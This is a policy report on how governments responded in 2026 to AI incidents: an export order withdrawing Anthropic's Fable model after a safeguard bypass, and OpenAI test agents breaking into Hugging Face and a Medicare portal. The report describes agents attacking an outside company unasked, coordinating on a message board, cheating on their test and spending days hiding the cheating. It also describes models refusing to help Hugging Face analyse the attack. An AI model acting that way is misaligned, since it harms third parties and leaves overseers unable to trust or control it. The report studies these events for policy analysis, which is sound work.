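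Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but others could check it, and cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same problem. If so, attackers lost little when Fable was withdrawn. The safeguards may still have been flawed. The method might have led to more dangerous abilities than those Amazon demonstrated, and a government could reasonably want that ruled out before letting hundreds of millions of people use the model. Anthropic said nobody had found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, and the government has published no evidence to the contrary.

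The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had widened access to an earlier version of Mythos, and the new users included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic promptly ended the company's access when asked. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened export controls over this kind of access a couple of weeks before the order. Relations were already poor because of Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon.

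### Who decided, and on what evidence

Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, according to Axios. Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, several White House aides and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, also took part in the discussions. Other departments did not formally review the order. Kessler told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter did not require such a review.

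At the same hearing, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that was CAISI's job. Transformer's reporting, however, suggests that CAISI's test results had little effect on the decision. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do.

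The department has not published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth. Even the order became public only because Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it on 16 June. Two days later, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations and asked whether other models had the same abilities, what would justify lifting the order and who would decide. The public still does not have full answers.

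CAISI was under instructions not to publish assessments, which made this worse. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the company's old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first round of changes inadequate. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability, but the public knows CAISI's view only through the company under investigation and an unnamed official.

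### The terms of return

Anthropic's engineers reached Washington within two days of the order, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which security experts say no developer can yet build. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access.

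Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Mythos 5 was less protected than Fable, but the government could approve its users by name. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless programming requests. The company also made four promises to the government:

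- early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before a broad release
- prompt warning of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work with the government and other developers on a voluntary industry standard

Anthropic acknowledges that these partly continue work it was already doing. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to help develop "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

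None of these published terms sets a threshold, so nobody outside the talks knows whether officials required a 99% success rate or would have accepted 90%. A rival that wanted to avoid a similar order could copy Anthropic's promises but could not work out how safe its model had to be.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the first to face this problem. On 26 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would, at the government's request, offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only as a preview to partners the administration had approved. The broader release was still on hold on 3 July, two days after Fable returned, while OpenAI held daily technical talks with officials. Axios reports that OpenAI knew little about what Anthropic and the White House had discussed. The administration later approved the model, and CAISI again played only a minor part.

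OpenAI was under no known export order, and the government may not have needed one. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best product for 18 days, which gave it good reason to agree to a request. Ten days before the Anthropic directive, Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to share advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release. The order was voluntary, but Kessler told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it.

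The GPT-5.6 delay also weakens the suspicion that the government was simply punishing Anthropic, since OpenAI had better relations with the White House and still had to wait. Some suspicion remains because OpenAI received a request and was able to launch on a limited basis, while Anthropic had to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

### Speed without a standard

The case is good evidence that a government can respond to a warning in days rather than months when it wants to. The shutdown came less than two days after Jassy's call, even though the president had promised to free AI companies from regulation.

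The speed depended on favourable circumstances, however. The NSA had already made the case for controls, Lutnick had a legal tool that needed no consultation, and both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls need physical chokepoints, which software lacks. Anthropic's servers provided one here, but they would not have done so if the company had published the models' weights. The order also could not restrict Kimi K2.7, which could reproduce the disputed findings.

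The government was also much quicker to act on the problem than to detect it. American and British officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the release went ahead. A private company raised the alarm, through a chief executive who happened to be talking to the White House. If someone less well connected had made the same finding, it might have gone no further than Anthropic.

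Anthropic argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything, because testers can find one in every current model. The government set no standard for recalls and never said what made this bypass different. Without a stated reason, companies cannot prepare for the next order, and Congress cannot tell a sound decision from a political one. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on its partner, and the case may discourage other companies from reporting flaws in products they have invested in.

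Some vagueness is defensible in an emergency, because nobody can write rules in advance for every dangerous ability. But officials could at least have a common measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two, which is a reason for someone other than the developers to have the final say on the scale.

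A statute could preserve the speed and still require a process. For example, it could let officials suspend a model immediately, then make them show the company their evidence within days and publish the test the model must pass to return. Anthropic had called for a legal power to block unsafe releases, so at least one developer might support such a law. But when Kessler was asked at the July hearing about the case for clearer rules, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

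## How governments responded to the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Eleven days after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. These agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and nobody had asked them to attack an outside company. The department had imposed the Fable 5 controls because of what the model might help someone do, whereas here an attack had already happened and OpenAI admitted it. The case therefore shows how governments respond when nobody disputes that something went wrong.

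The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July and said the intruder was probably an autonomous AI system. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. According to Financial Express' *AI kill switch coming soon*, these were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on general release, and an unreleased model. The agents had accessed some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials.

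OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's president, Chris Painter, presented the main findings to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, as Liu reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which about 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack. They spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on the test. The senators got these findings from a nonprofit working with OpenAI's cooperation rather than from a government investigator.

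### Measures already under way in July

Several bills appeared in Washington within days of OpenAI's disclosure, but most of the work on them had started earlier. The best known is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. The draft is stamped 13 July, three days before the intrusion became public. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) still cites both the Hugging Face attack and the Fable shutdown as reasons to pass the bill.

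Moran had introduced a separate bill on AI incident reporting in June. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had proposed compulsory testing by the National Security Agency shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, then said the incident was "precisely why" the country needed it. Henrys's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* also describes a bill from six House members that would require independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. The description fits the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan developed from a draft they had released in June.

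The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Hugging Face intrusion probably didn't prompt the investigation, though it gave investigators a specific incident to ask about. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates the start of the investigation to the summer, and Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion.

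The FTC later sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and plans to seek testimony from top executives. These requests suggest that investigators want to compare what the companies told customers with what happened. The FTC's authority is strongest there, because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. That authority is poorly suited to cases where a badly contained experiment inside a developer's own network harms another company.

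As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with American industry's lead than with regulation. His two roles may conflict, though this does not show that he will be lenient with the companies.

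### What the kill switch bill would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to keep a working way to shut the system down or cut off its users, and report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.

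If the homeland security secretary determined that such an incident had occurred, he or she could order the company to restrict or shut down the system, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

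This would clearly improve on the procedure used in June 2026, when the Commerce Department stretched export law to apply to Fable. The secretary would have to make a formal finding and report it to Congress, and the company could go to court. Lieu argued, with the Fable episode in mind, that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure."

However, the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this doubt and adds that one of the models was not available to customers. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to expose a system's flaws) as testing in "a controlled environment". OpenAI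 could reply that the bill does not define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments.

The exemption makes sense because developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and they might look less hard if they had to file a federal report on each discovery. Limiting the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would keep this benefit while still requiring developers to report an attack on a third party.

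The bill would not have let Homeland Security take Fable offline unless officials had evidence of an actual incident. Its emergency power depends on a finding that a covered incident "has occurred", and Amazon's researchers had found only a way past some safeguards. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both cases, but the July draft, as worded, might not have applied to either of them.

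### What followed the intrusion

At first, Kratsios received a briefing and monitored the situation for the White House, but the administration announced nothing like the order it had issued against Anthropic the month before. The talks that had delayed GPT-5.6 Sol until 9 July were about safeguards, which mostly limit what customers can get from a model and do little to contain agents on the developer's own network. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Peter Wallich, who used to work at the British institute, as saying that most AI regulation is "fundamentally limited" because it doesn't cover models that a company uses internally.

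The clearest legislative result of the intrusion was a bill to create security standards for AI agents, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced on 3 September. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the breach.

By mid-September, Congress was also reacting to warnings about AI's dangers from the heads of AI companies. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their AI bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models. But they had introduced a bill of this kind in September 2025, before both the intrusion and the warnings.

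The leadership was less eager. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-police". President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), no bill had enough support to pass, and Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that week. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the November elections "essentially shut".

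The main congressional hearing took place on 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, before a Homeland Security subcommittee that Hawley chairs. He invited OpenAI's Sam Altman, who declined. Hawley suggested making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that computer crime laws are hard to apply to autonomous systems because they usually require proof of human intent. He asked Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, for agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

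Much of the disagreement at the hearing was about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government which controls its internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. The day before the hearing, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It asked for a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems, not for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

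None of this had produced a binding federal law on frontier AI by 1 December. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee, though Lieu had won a senior post in the House Democratic leadership and hoped to pass it before the new Congress began in January. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes a new bipartisan AI caucus in the House that plans to look into the causes of AI incidents as they happen and advise Congress on its response. The caucus could be useful in an emergency, but it is an informal group of members and cannot order a company to do anything.

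Democrats won both chambers in November, but Trump can still veto a bill. Overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favour, that would require 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators, based on figures from Lau and colleagues. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that kill switches and compulsory incident reporting might attract that many votes. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

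The European Union, which already had an AI law, sent information requests. American officials were still debating which powers to create.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In Australia, the government was itself the victim. OpenAI learned in August 2026 of unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. OpenAI would have missed a 15-day deadline like the one in the Kill Switch Act if it learned of the access before 26 August.

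A parliamentary hearing followed in October, between three and seven weeks after OpenAI told the government. The US Senate took longer, holding its hearing ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. One case from each country proves little, and Congress is in recess for much of August. But a government probably finds it harder to treat an intrusion as a private matter between two companies when the target is a service most of its citizens use.

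The Australian case also shows how much a government can depend on the developer for information. Hugging Face detected its own intruder and told the public within three days of the attack's end, but Australia had to wait for the company responsible to notify it. American agencies had a similar but milder experience in September, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The company said the models had reached only public information. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that policymakers don't know how many such incidents happen because companies may never report them.

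### When an event changes policy

Political scientists have studied for decades why some shocks lead to new laws and others don't. John Kingdon interviewed people in and around American health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He describes three largely separate streams: problems gain and lose attention, specialists develop proposals, and politics shift with elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. A "policy window" opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics change. Reform becomes likely if someone then joins a problem to a ready proposal and a willing government.

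Opportunities to change policy tend to pass quickly. People may decide that they have dealt with the problem, give up after a failed attempt or turn to the next crisis. After the 2026 intrusion, Congress had a clear problem and many proposals, perhaps too many for members to unite behind one, but it lacked political agreement. The president and the House speaker opposed binding rules, and an election was weeks away.

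According to Kingdon's theory, advocates usually write their proposals first and then wait for a problem to attach them to. The Kill Switch Act is dated before the intrusion, so the intrusion did not inspire the bill, but it may still have improved the bill's chances.

Thomas Birkland studied such shocks in *After Disaster* (1997), which covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, with the harm concentrated in a particular place or community. The public and policymakers also learn of it at almost the same time. Such an event can push an issue up the agenda, but it is more likely to change law when organised groups use it to argue for a particular remedy. Birkland found that a community of scientists and engineers pressed for better earthquake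 preparation. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress concentrated on relief after the storm.

The Hugging Face intrusion fits most of this definition. It was sudden and new, and it suggested that worse incidents would follow, even though the known damage was small. AI policy also has many organised advocates, several of whom endorsed the Kill Switch Act the day it was introduced.

The intrusion fits the condition about timing less well. Everyone can see an oil spill, but the developer is the first to see an accident inside its own network. The public learned of OpenAI's role five days after it learned of the break-in, and of much of the agents' behaviour weeks later. OpenAI could choose how to present its role, and its announcement described the two companies as partners addressing a security incident. The Medicare case departs further from Birkland's definition because the affected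 government had to wait for the company to tell it. Compulsory incident reporting would therefore inform regulators and also make AI accidents more likely to work as focusing events.

### Sputnik, thalidomide and Three Mile Island

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. It hurt nobody, but Americans took it as proof that they were falling behind a dangerous rival. Within a year Congress had created NASA and approved a large programme to support science education. A shock can make a government speed up a technology if people think the danger is losing a race. Ernst's argument about China would likewise favour speeding up AI.

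Thalidomide had the opposite effect. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, where Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve it. Senator Estes Kefauver was already promoting a bill largely about drug prices. After the scandal became front-page news in July 1962, Congress dropped the main pricing measures and passed strict testing rules within three months. Until then, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time, much as a developer could release an unexamined model under OpenAI's 2026 blueprint. The new law required companies to get the FDA's approval first.

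Some AI experts had predicted that governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI," a reference to the partial meltdown at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant in March 1979. The accident caused no immediate deaths, but President Carter appointed a commission within two weeks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. The accident also sped up an existing decline in reactor orders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had the power to shut down a plant, as the FDA already had the power to keep a drug off the market, but the United States has no comparable AI agency to strengthen.

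### Whether warning shots force action

The events of 2026 partly support the optimistic view that a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe, makes inaction politically impossible. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed national security officials in April, and by June a White House opposed to regulation had issued the Fable order. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face attack might not bring regulation on its own, but that several such moments together could. So far, these events have changed the actions of American officials more than American law.

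Other people think a warning shot works only if the public and politicians already have an explanation that fits it. Someone who sees AI as ordinary software may conclude from the intrusion that OpenAI ran a careless laboratory. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, suspected "a control failure" of this kind. Marius Hobbhahn, whose 2022 scenario described the public forgetting each AI accident within days, told senators that "these are our warning shots" and called for independent evaluation throughout a model's development. Both accounts may be true, but Williams's suggests a need for better security, while Hobbhahn's also requires outside scrutiny of how companies build the models.

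People drew very different lessons about open models from the intrusion. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model in its defence because leading American models misclassified its analysis of the attack as an attack and refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models instead, and said they would then have a duty to protect the people they had deprived of a means of defence.

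If this view is right, advocates have to explain the danger before an accident, because afterwards people will fit the accident into what they already believe. The view is probably too strong for disasters with many visible victims. In 1962, few legislators needed to know pharmacology to understand what thalidomide had done. The view applies better to an event like the Hugging Face intrusion, which did little harm and mattered mostly for what it implied about future systems.

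A more hopeful argument is that politicians will regulate AI to protect their own lives. Most regulation protects other people, but an AI catastrophe could kill legislators and their families too. A senator who truly expected this would have a reason to act that no campaign donation could outweigh. But it is hard to convince senators of the danger. Johnson has called fears of human extinction overstated, and a politician who accepts the danger may still fear a rival country more. American and Soviet leaders knew that nuclear war could kill them, yet they built more weapons for decades. They eventually signed arms control treaties, so self-preservation can lead politicians to act, though slowly.

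The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, tested how far an event might change sceptics' minds. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were mostly generalist forecasters with excellent records, and the 11 "concerned" participants were specialists who put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at about 20%. The two groups debated and looked for questions, answerable by 2030, whose outcomes would most change their estimates. They then estimated how likely they would consider a catastrophe after each outcome. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of the study.

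A severe AI-caused event would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%, so they would still have thought catastrophe very unlikely. The concerned group expected to become less worried after such an event, apparently because people might respond to it. The event could therefore bring the two groups slightly closer together.

These figures suggest that one accident is unlikely to create a consensus. But they come from 11 people answering a hypothetical question three years before the Hugging Face intrusion, and experienced forecasters may shift their views less than politicians facing angry voters. The figures also measure belief in existential catastrophe, not support for regulation. A sceptic who puts that risk at 0.25% can still want a law against AI agents breaking into hospitals, because most safety law deals with harms much less severe than extinction.

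The most pessimistic forecast is that governments will respond weakly or do the wrong thing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, argued in 2022 that warning shots would probably change little. He pointed to Covid-19, which killed millions of people without leading governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses. In 2026, voluntary steps such as the companies' training pauses and the White House Accord may have weakened the case for a law by making it seem that someone had dealt with the problem. Kingdon lists this as one of the ways a policy window closes.

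The evidence up to December suggests that the American response was more weak than misdirected. Most of the leading bills addressed real gaps, but none had passed. It is too early to call this a failure, because the evidence covers less than five months after the intrusion, and Congress took almost a year to finish its main response to Sputnik. Congress passed the thalidomide law much faster, but in 1962 it already had an advanced bill, an established regulator, and a president, Kennedy, who wanted to sign the bill.

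## American cyber emergency capacity during cuts and shutdowns

The Hugging Face intrusion did little damage, and the company caught the intruder itself. If AI agents broke into a water utility or a hospital network, the owner would probably need federal help, much of it from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security and is separate from CAISI, the institute that tests AI models. It defends the networks of civilian federal agencies, works with the owners of critical infrastructure and coordinates the response to cyberattacks. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that CISA has also begun building a classified system for judging which AI models are powerful enough to need government scrutiny.

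Between January 2025 and November 2026, CISA went through mass layoffs, two shutdowns and two lapses in a law that much of its work depends on.

### Staff losses since January 2025

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 in December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts* (2026). That is a 28% drop, which politicians often round up to a third, and more people left in early 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts* reports that, according to figures cited at a November 2026 hearing, the agency still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025.

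Some of the people who left would have been useful in an AI emergency. Bhakta reports that the cuts included members of CISA's red teams, who stage attacks to find weaknesses before real intruders do. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* adds that the agency effectively closed the division that worked with companies, states and foreign governments. Two centres that share threat information with state and local governments also lost their funding.

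The administration says the cuts returned CISA to its main job. In January 2026 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director, told a House committee that the agency needed a more skilled workforce, "not a larger one" (HSToday's *Acting CISA Chief Defends Workforce Cuts, Declares Agency ‘Back on Mission’* (2026)). In written testimony the next month, Gottumukkala (2026) pointed to three emergency directives CISA issued in 2025 to protect federal networks. The agency has kept working since then, and in July 2026 it identified a threat to water systems and briefed people in the states about it.

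Gottumukkala had been less confident in private. In a November 2025 memo to staff, obtained by Cybersecurity Dive, he wrote that the loss of personnel had "limited CISA's ability" to support national security, and that about 40% of posts in key areas were vacant. He was arguing for new hiring, which gave him a reason to stress the gaps, but he was also describing the results of his own government's policy, so the memo deserves more weight than the testimony. There is still little systematic evidence of how the cuts affected CISA's work. In August 2026 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out.

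CISA's independence is also in doubt. Trump dismissed its first director, Christopher Krebs, in 2020 for rejecting claims that the presidential election had been stolen, and the agency has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. His latest nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, refused at his November hearing to call the 2021 Capitol riot an attack. Senator Richard Blumenthal said LoSapio's lack of independence from the White House disqualified him, according to CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing*. After a serious AI incident, CISA's director might have to tell the president that a company he favours was responsible.

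### The shutdowns

When Congress fails to fund an agency, the agency must furlough, or temporarily send home, most employees whose work does not protect life or property. Much of the federal government shut down this way from 1 October to 12 November 2025. During the shutdown, the Department of Homeland Security announced layoffs at CISA in addition to the furloughs. Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025) reports that the layoffs affected the divisions for infrastructure security and for work with outside partners.

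In January 2026, congressional negotiators agreed on a Homeland Security spending bill that included money for CISA to fill "critical" posts. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) warned that the bill could stall because some Democrats wanted new limits on immigration enforcement. The department later went without funding for 76 days, a period MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees* calls historic.

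Five weeks into that shutdown, CISA's new acting director, Nick Andersen, told a House committee that only about 40% of the workforce was still working. If the headcount was close to December's, that was roughly 960 people. The agency had employed 3,300 fourteen months earlier. MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says* quotes Andersen as saying that six highly technical specialists, in areas such as threat hunting (the search for intruders already inside a network), had resigned in a single day. Unlike furloughs, resignations leave gaps that last beyond the shutdown, until CISA hires replacements.

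CISA kept sharing intelligence during the shutdown, though Andersen said its capacity to do so was under growing strain. Most planning and preventive work stopped or shrank. The agency also postponed its March and April public meetings on the cyber incident reporting rule and held them in June. Congress ordered the rule in 2022, and it will give infrastructure companies 72 hours to report a major cyber incident. CISA had already missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) says the agency was aiming to finish in September.

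CISA would keep some emergency staff during another shutdown. The experience of 2026 suggests that the agency would still answer requests for help, but might have fewer experts to send. LoSapio therefore overstated the problem in telling senators that another shutdown would be like calling 911 and having nobody pick up.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

CISA sees only some of the networks it is supposed to help protect, so it depends on companies to report what they find. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages them to voluntarily share both "cyber threat indicators", such as the technical traces of an attack, and measures that stop attacks.

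Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) describes the law's main protections. Companies are not liable for monitoring their own systems for threats, or for disclosing personal information related to a threat. Competitors can exchange warnings without breaking antitrust law. Shared information is exempt from freedom of information requests and remains protected as a trade secret or a confidential legal communication. Federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity.

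Suppose a bank discovers that an AI agent has entered its network through an unknown flaw in software that other banks also use. While the law is in force, the bank can send the details to CISA and the other banks the same afternoon. If the law has lapsed, the bank can still share them but takes on legal risk, so its lawyers may first want to remove customers' data, check whether it is safe to talk to competitors, and consider whether a journalist could obtain the file. During that delay, the agent may use the same flaw to enter another bank.

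The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has renewed it three times since. The first renewal came on 12 November and lasted until 30 January 2026. The law then lapsed for several days before Trump signed a second renewal on 3 February, which applied retroactively and ran until 30 September 2026. The third extended it to 11 December.

Few people in Washington oppose the cyber information-sharing law. Utility Dive reports that the administration strongly supports a long renewal. But Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has held up a renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech (Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026)). The House included an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill, but a Senate vote to begin debate on that bill failed in July. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses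 Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) attributes the failure to Democratic objections over Iran and the bill's cost, which were unrelated to information sharing.

The lapses may have done little harm. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) says the first lapse seems to have had only a limited effect on sharing. Companies may have kept their existing habits, or expected Congress to protect them later, as it did. However, six weeks without a major emergency is a weak test. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, credits the act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking campaign against American telecommunications companies. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the intruders and shared what they learned with 80 countries. Wiley Rein advises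 companies that benefit from the act, and the response might have succeeded without it, but delay would do the most harm in a case like this.

AI has made the law more important. The Treasury's Gold Eagle initiative brings companies and federal agencies together to find and patch software flaws quickly, in response to AI models that can discover them. Industry associations told House leaders in July that the administration considered the programme "fundamentally at risk" if the law expired.

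### Why average capacity misleads

Suppose again, for illustration, that each of the four conditions (technical capacity, legal authority, independence and political will) holds with a probability of 0.8 in normal times. The chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If a crisis lowers each probability to 0.6, that chance falls to about 0.13. A one-quarter drop in the probability of each condition therefore cuts the chance of a full response by more than two-thirds.

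A yearly average would hide most of this drop. If one week in ten is a crisis week, all four conditions hold about 38% of the time over the year (0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × 0.13), close to the normal 41%. But if serious incidents happen only in crisis weeks, the government has a 13% chance of responding fully to one.

Incidents and weak responses can coincide because they share a cause. At the end of September 2025, Congress's failure to pass a spending bill closed much of the government and let the information-sharing law lapse, since Congress had planned to renew the law through its spending bills. CISA lost staff time and companies lost legal protection on the same night. A shutdown can also make an attack more likely. In March Andersen wrote that "CISA is shut down, but our adversaries are not." Preventive work stops during a shutdown, and attackers can learn of it from the news.

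Progress in AI could make attacks easier, by producing models that are better at finding software flaws, while also adding to CISA's workload and raising the pay of the specialists it needs. An attack on communications could be even worse, because responders use the same networks. In November 2026 the National Security Agency lost an internal network that carries classified messages. The agency blamed routine maintenance, but an attacker who caused the same failure would also have slowed the investigation.

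The figure of 0.13 still depends on the assumption that the four conditions fail independently. If a shared cause makes them fail together, the chance that all four hold in a crisis could be as high as 0.6, compared with 0.8 in normal times. The fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is also an assumption, and some crises may strengthen political will enough to offset a loss elsewhere.

### Readiness in other countries

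Few other governments have well-developed arrangements for an AI emergency. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the report, which researchers in Beijing wrote.

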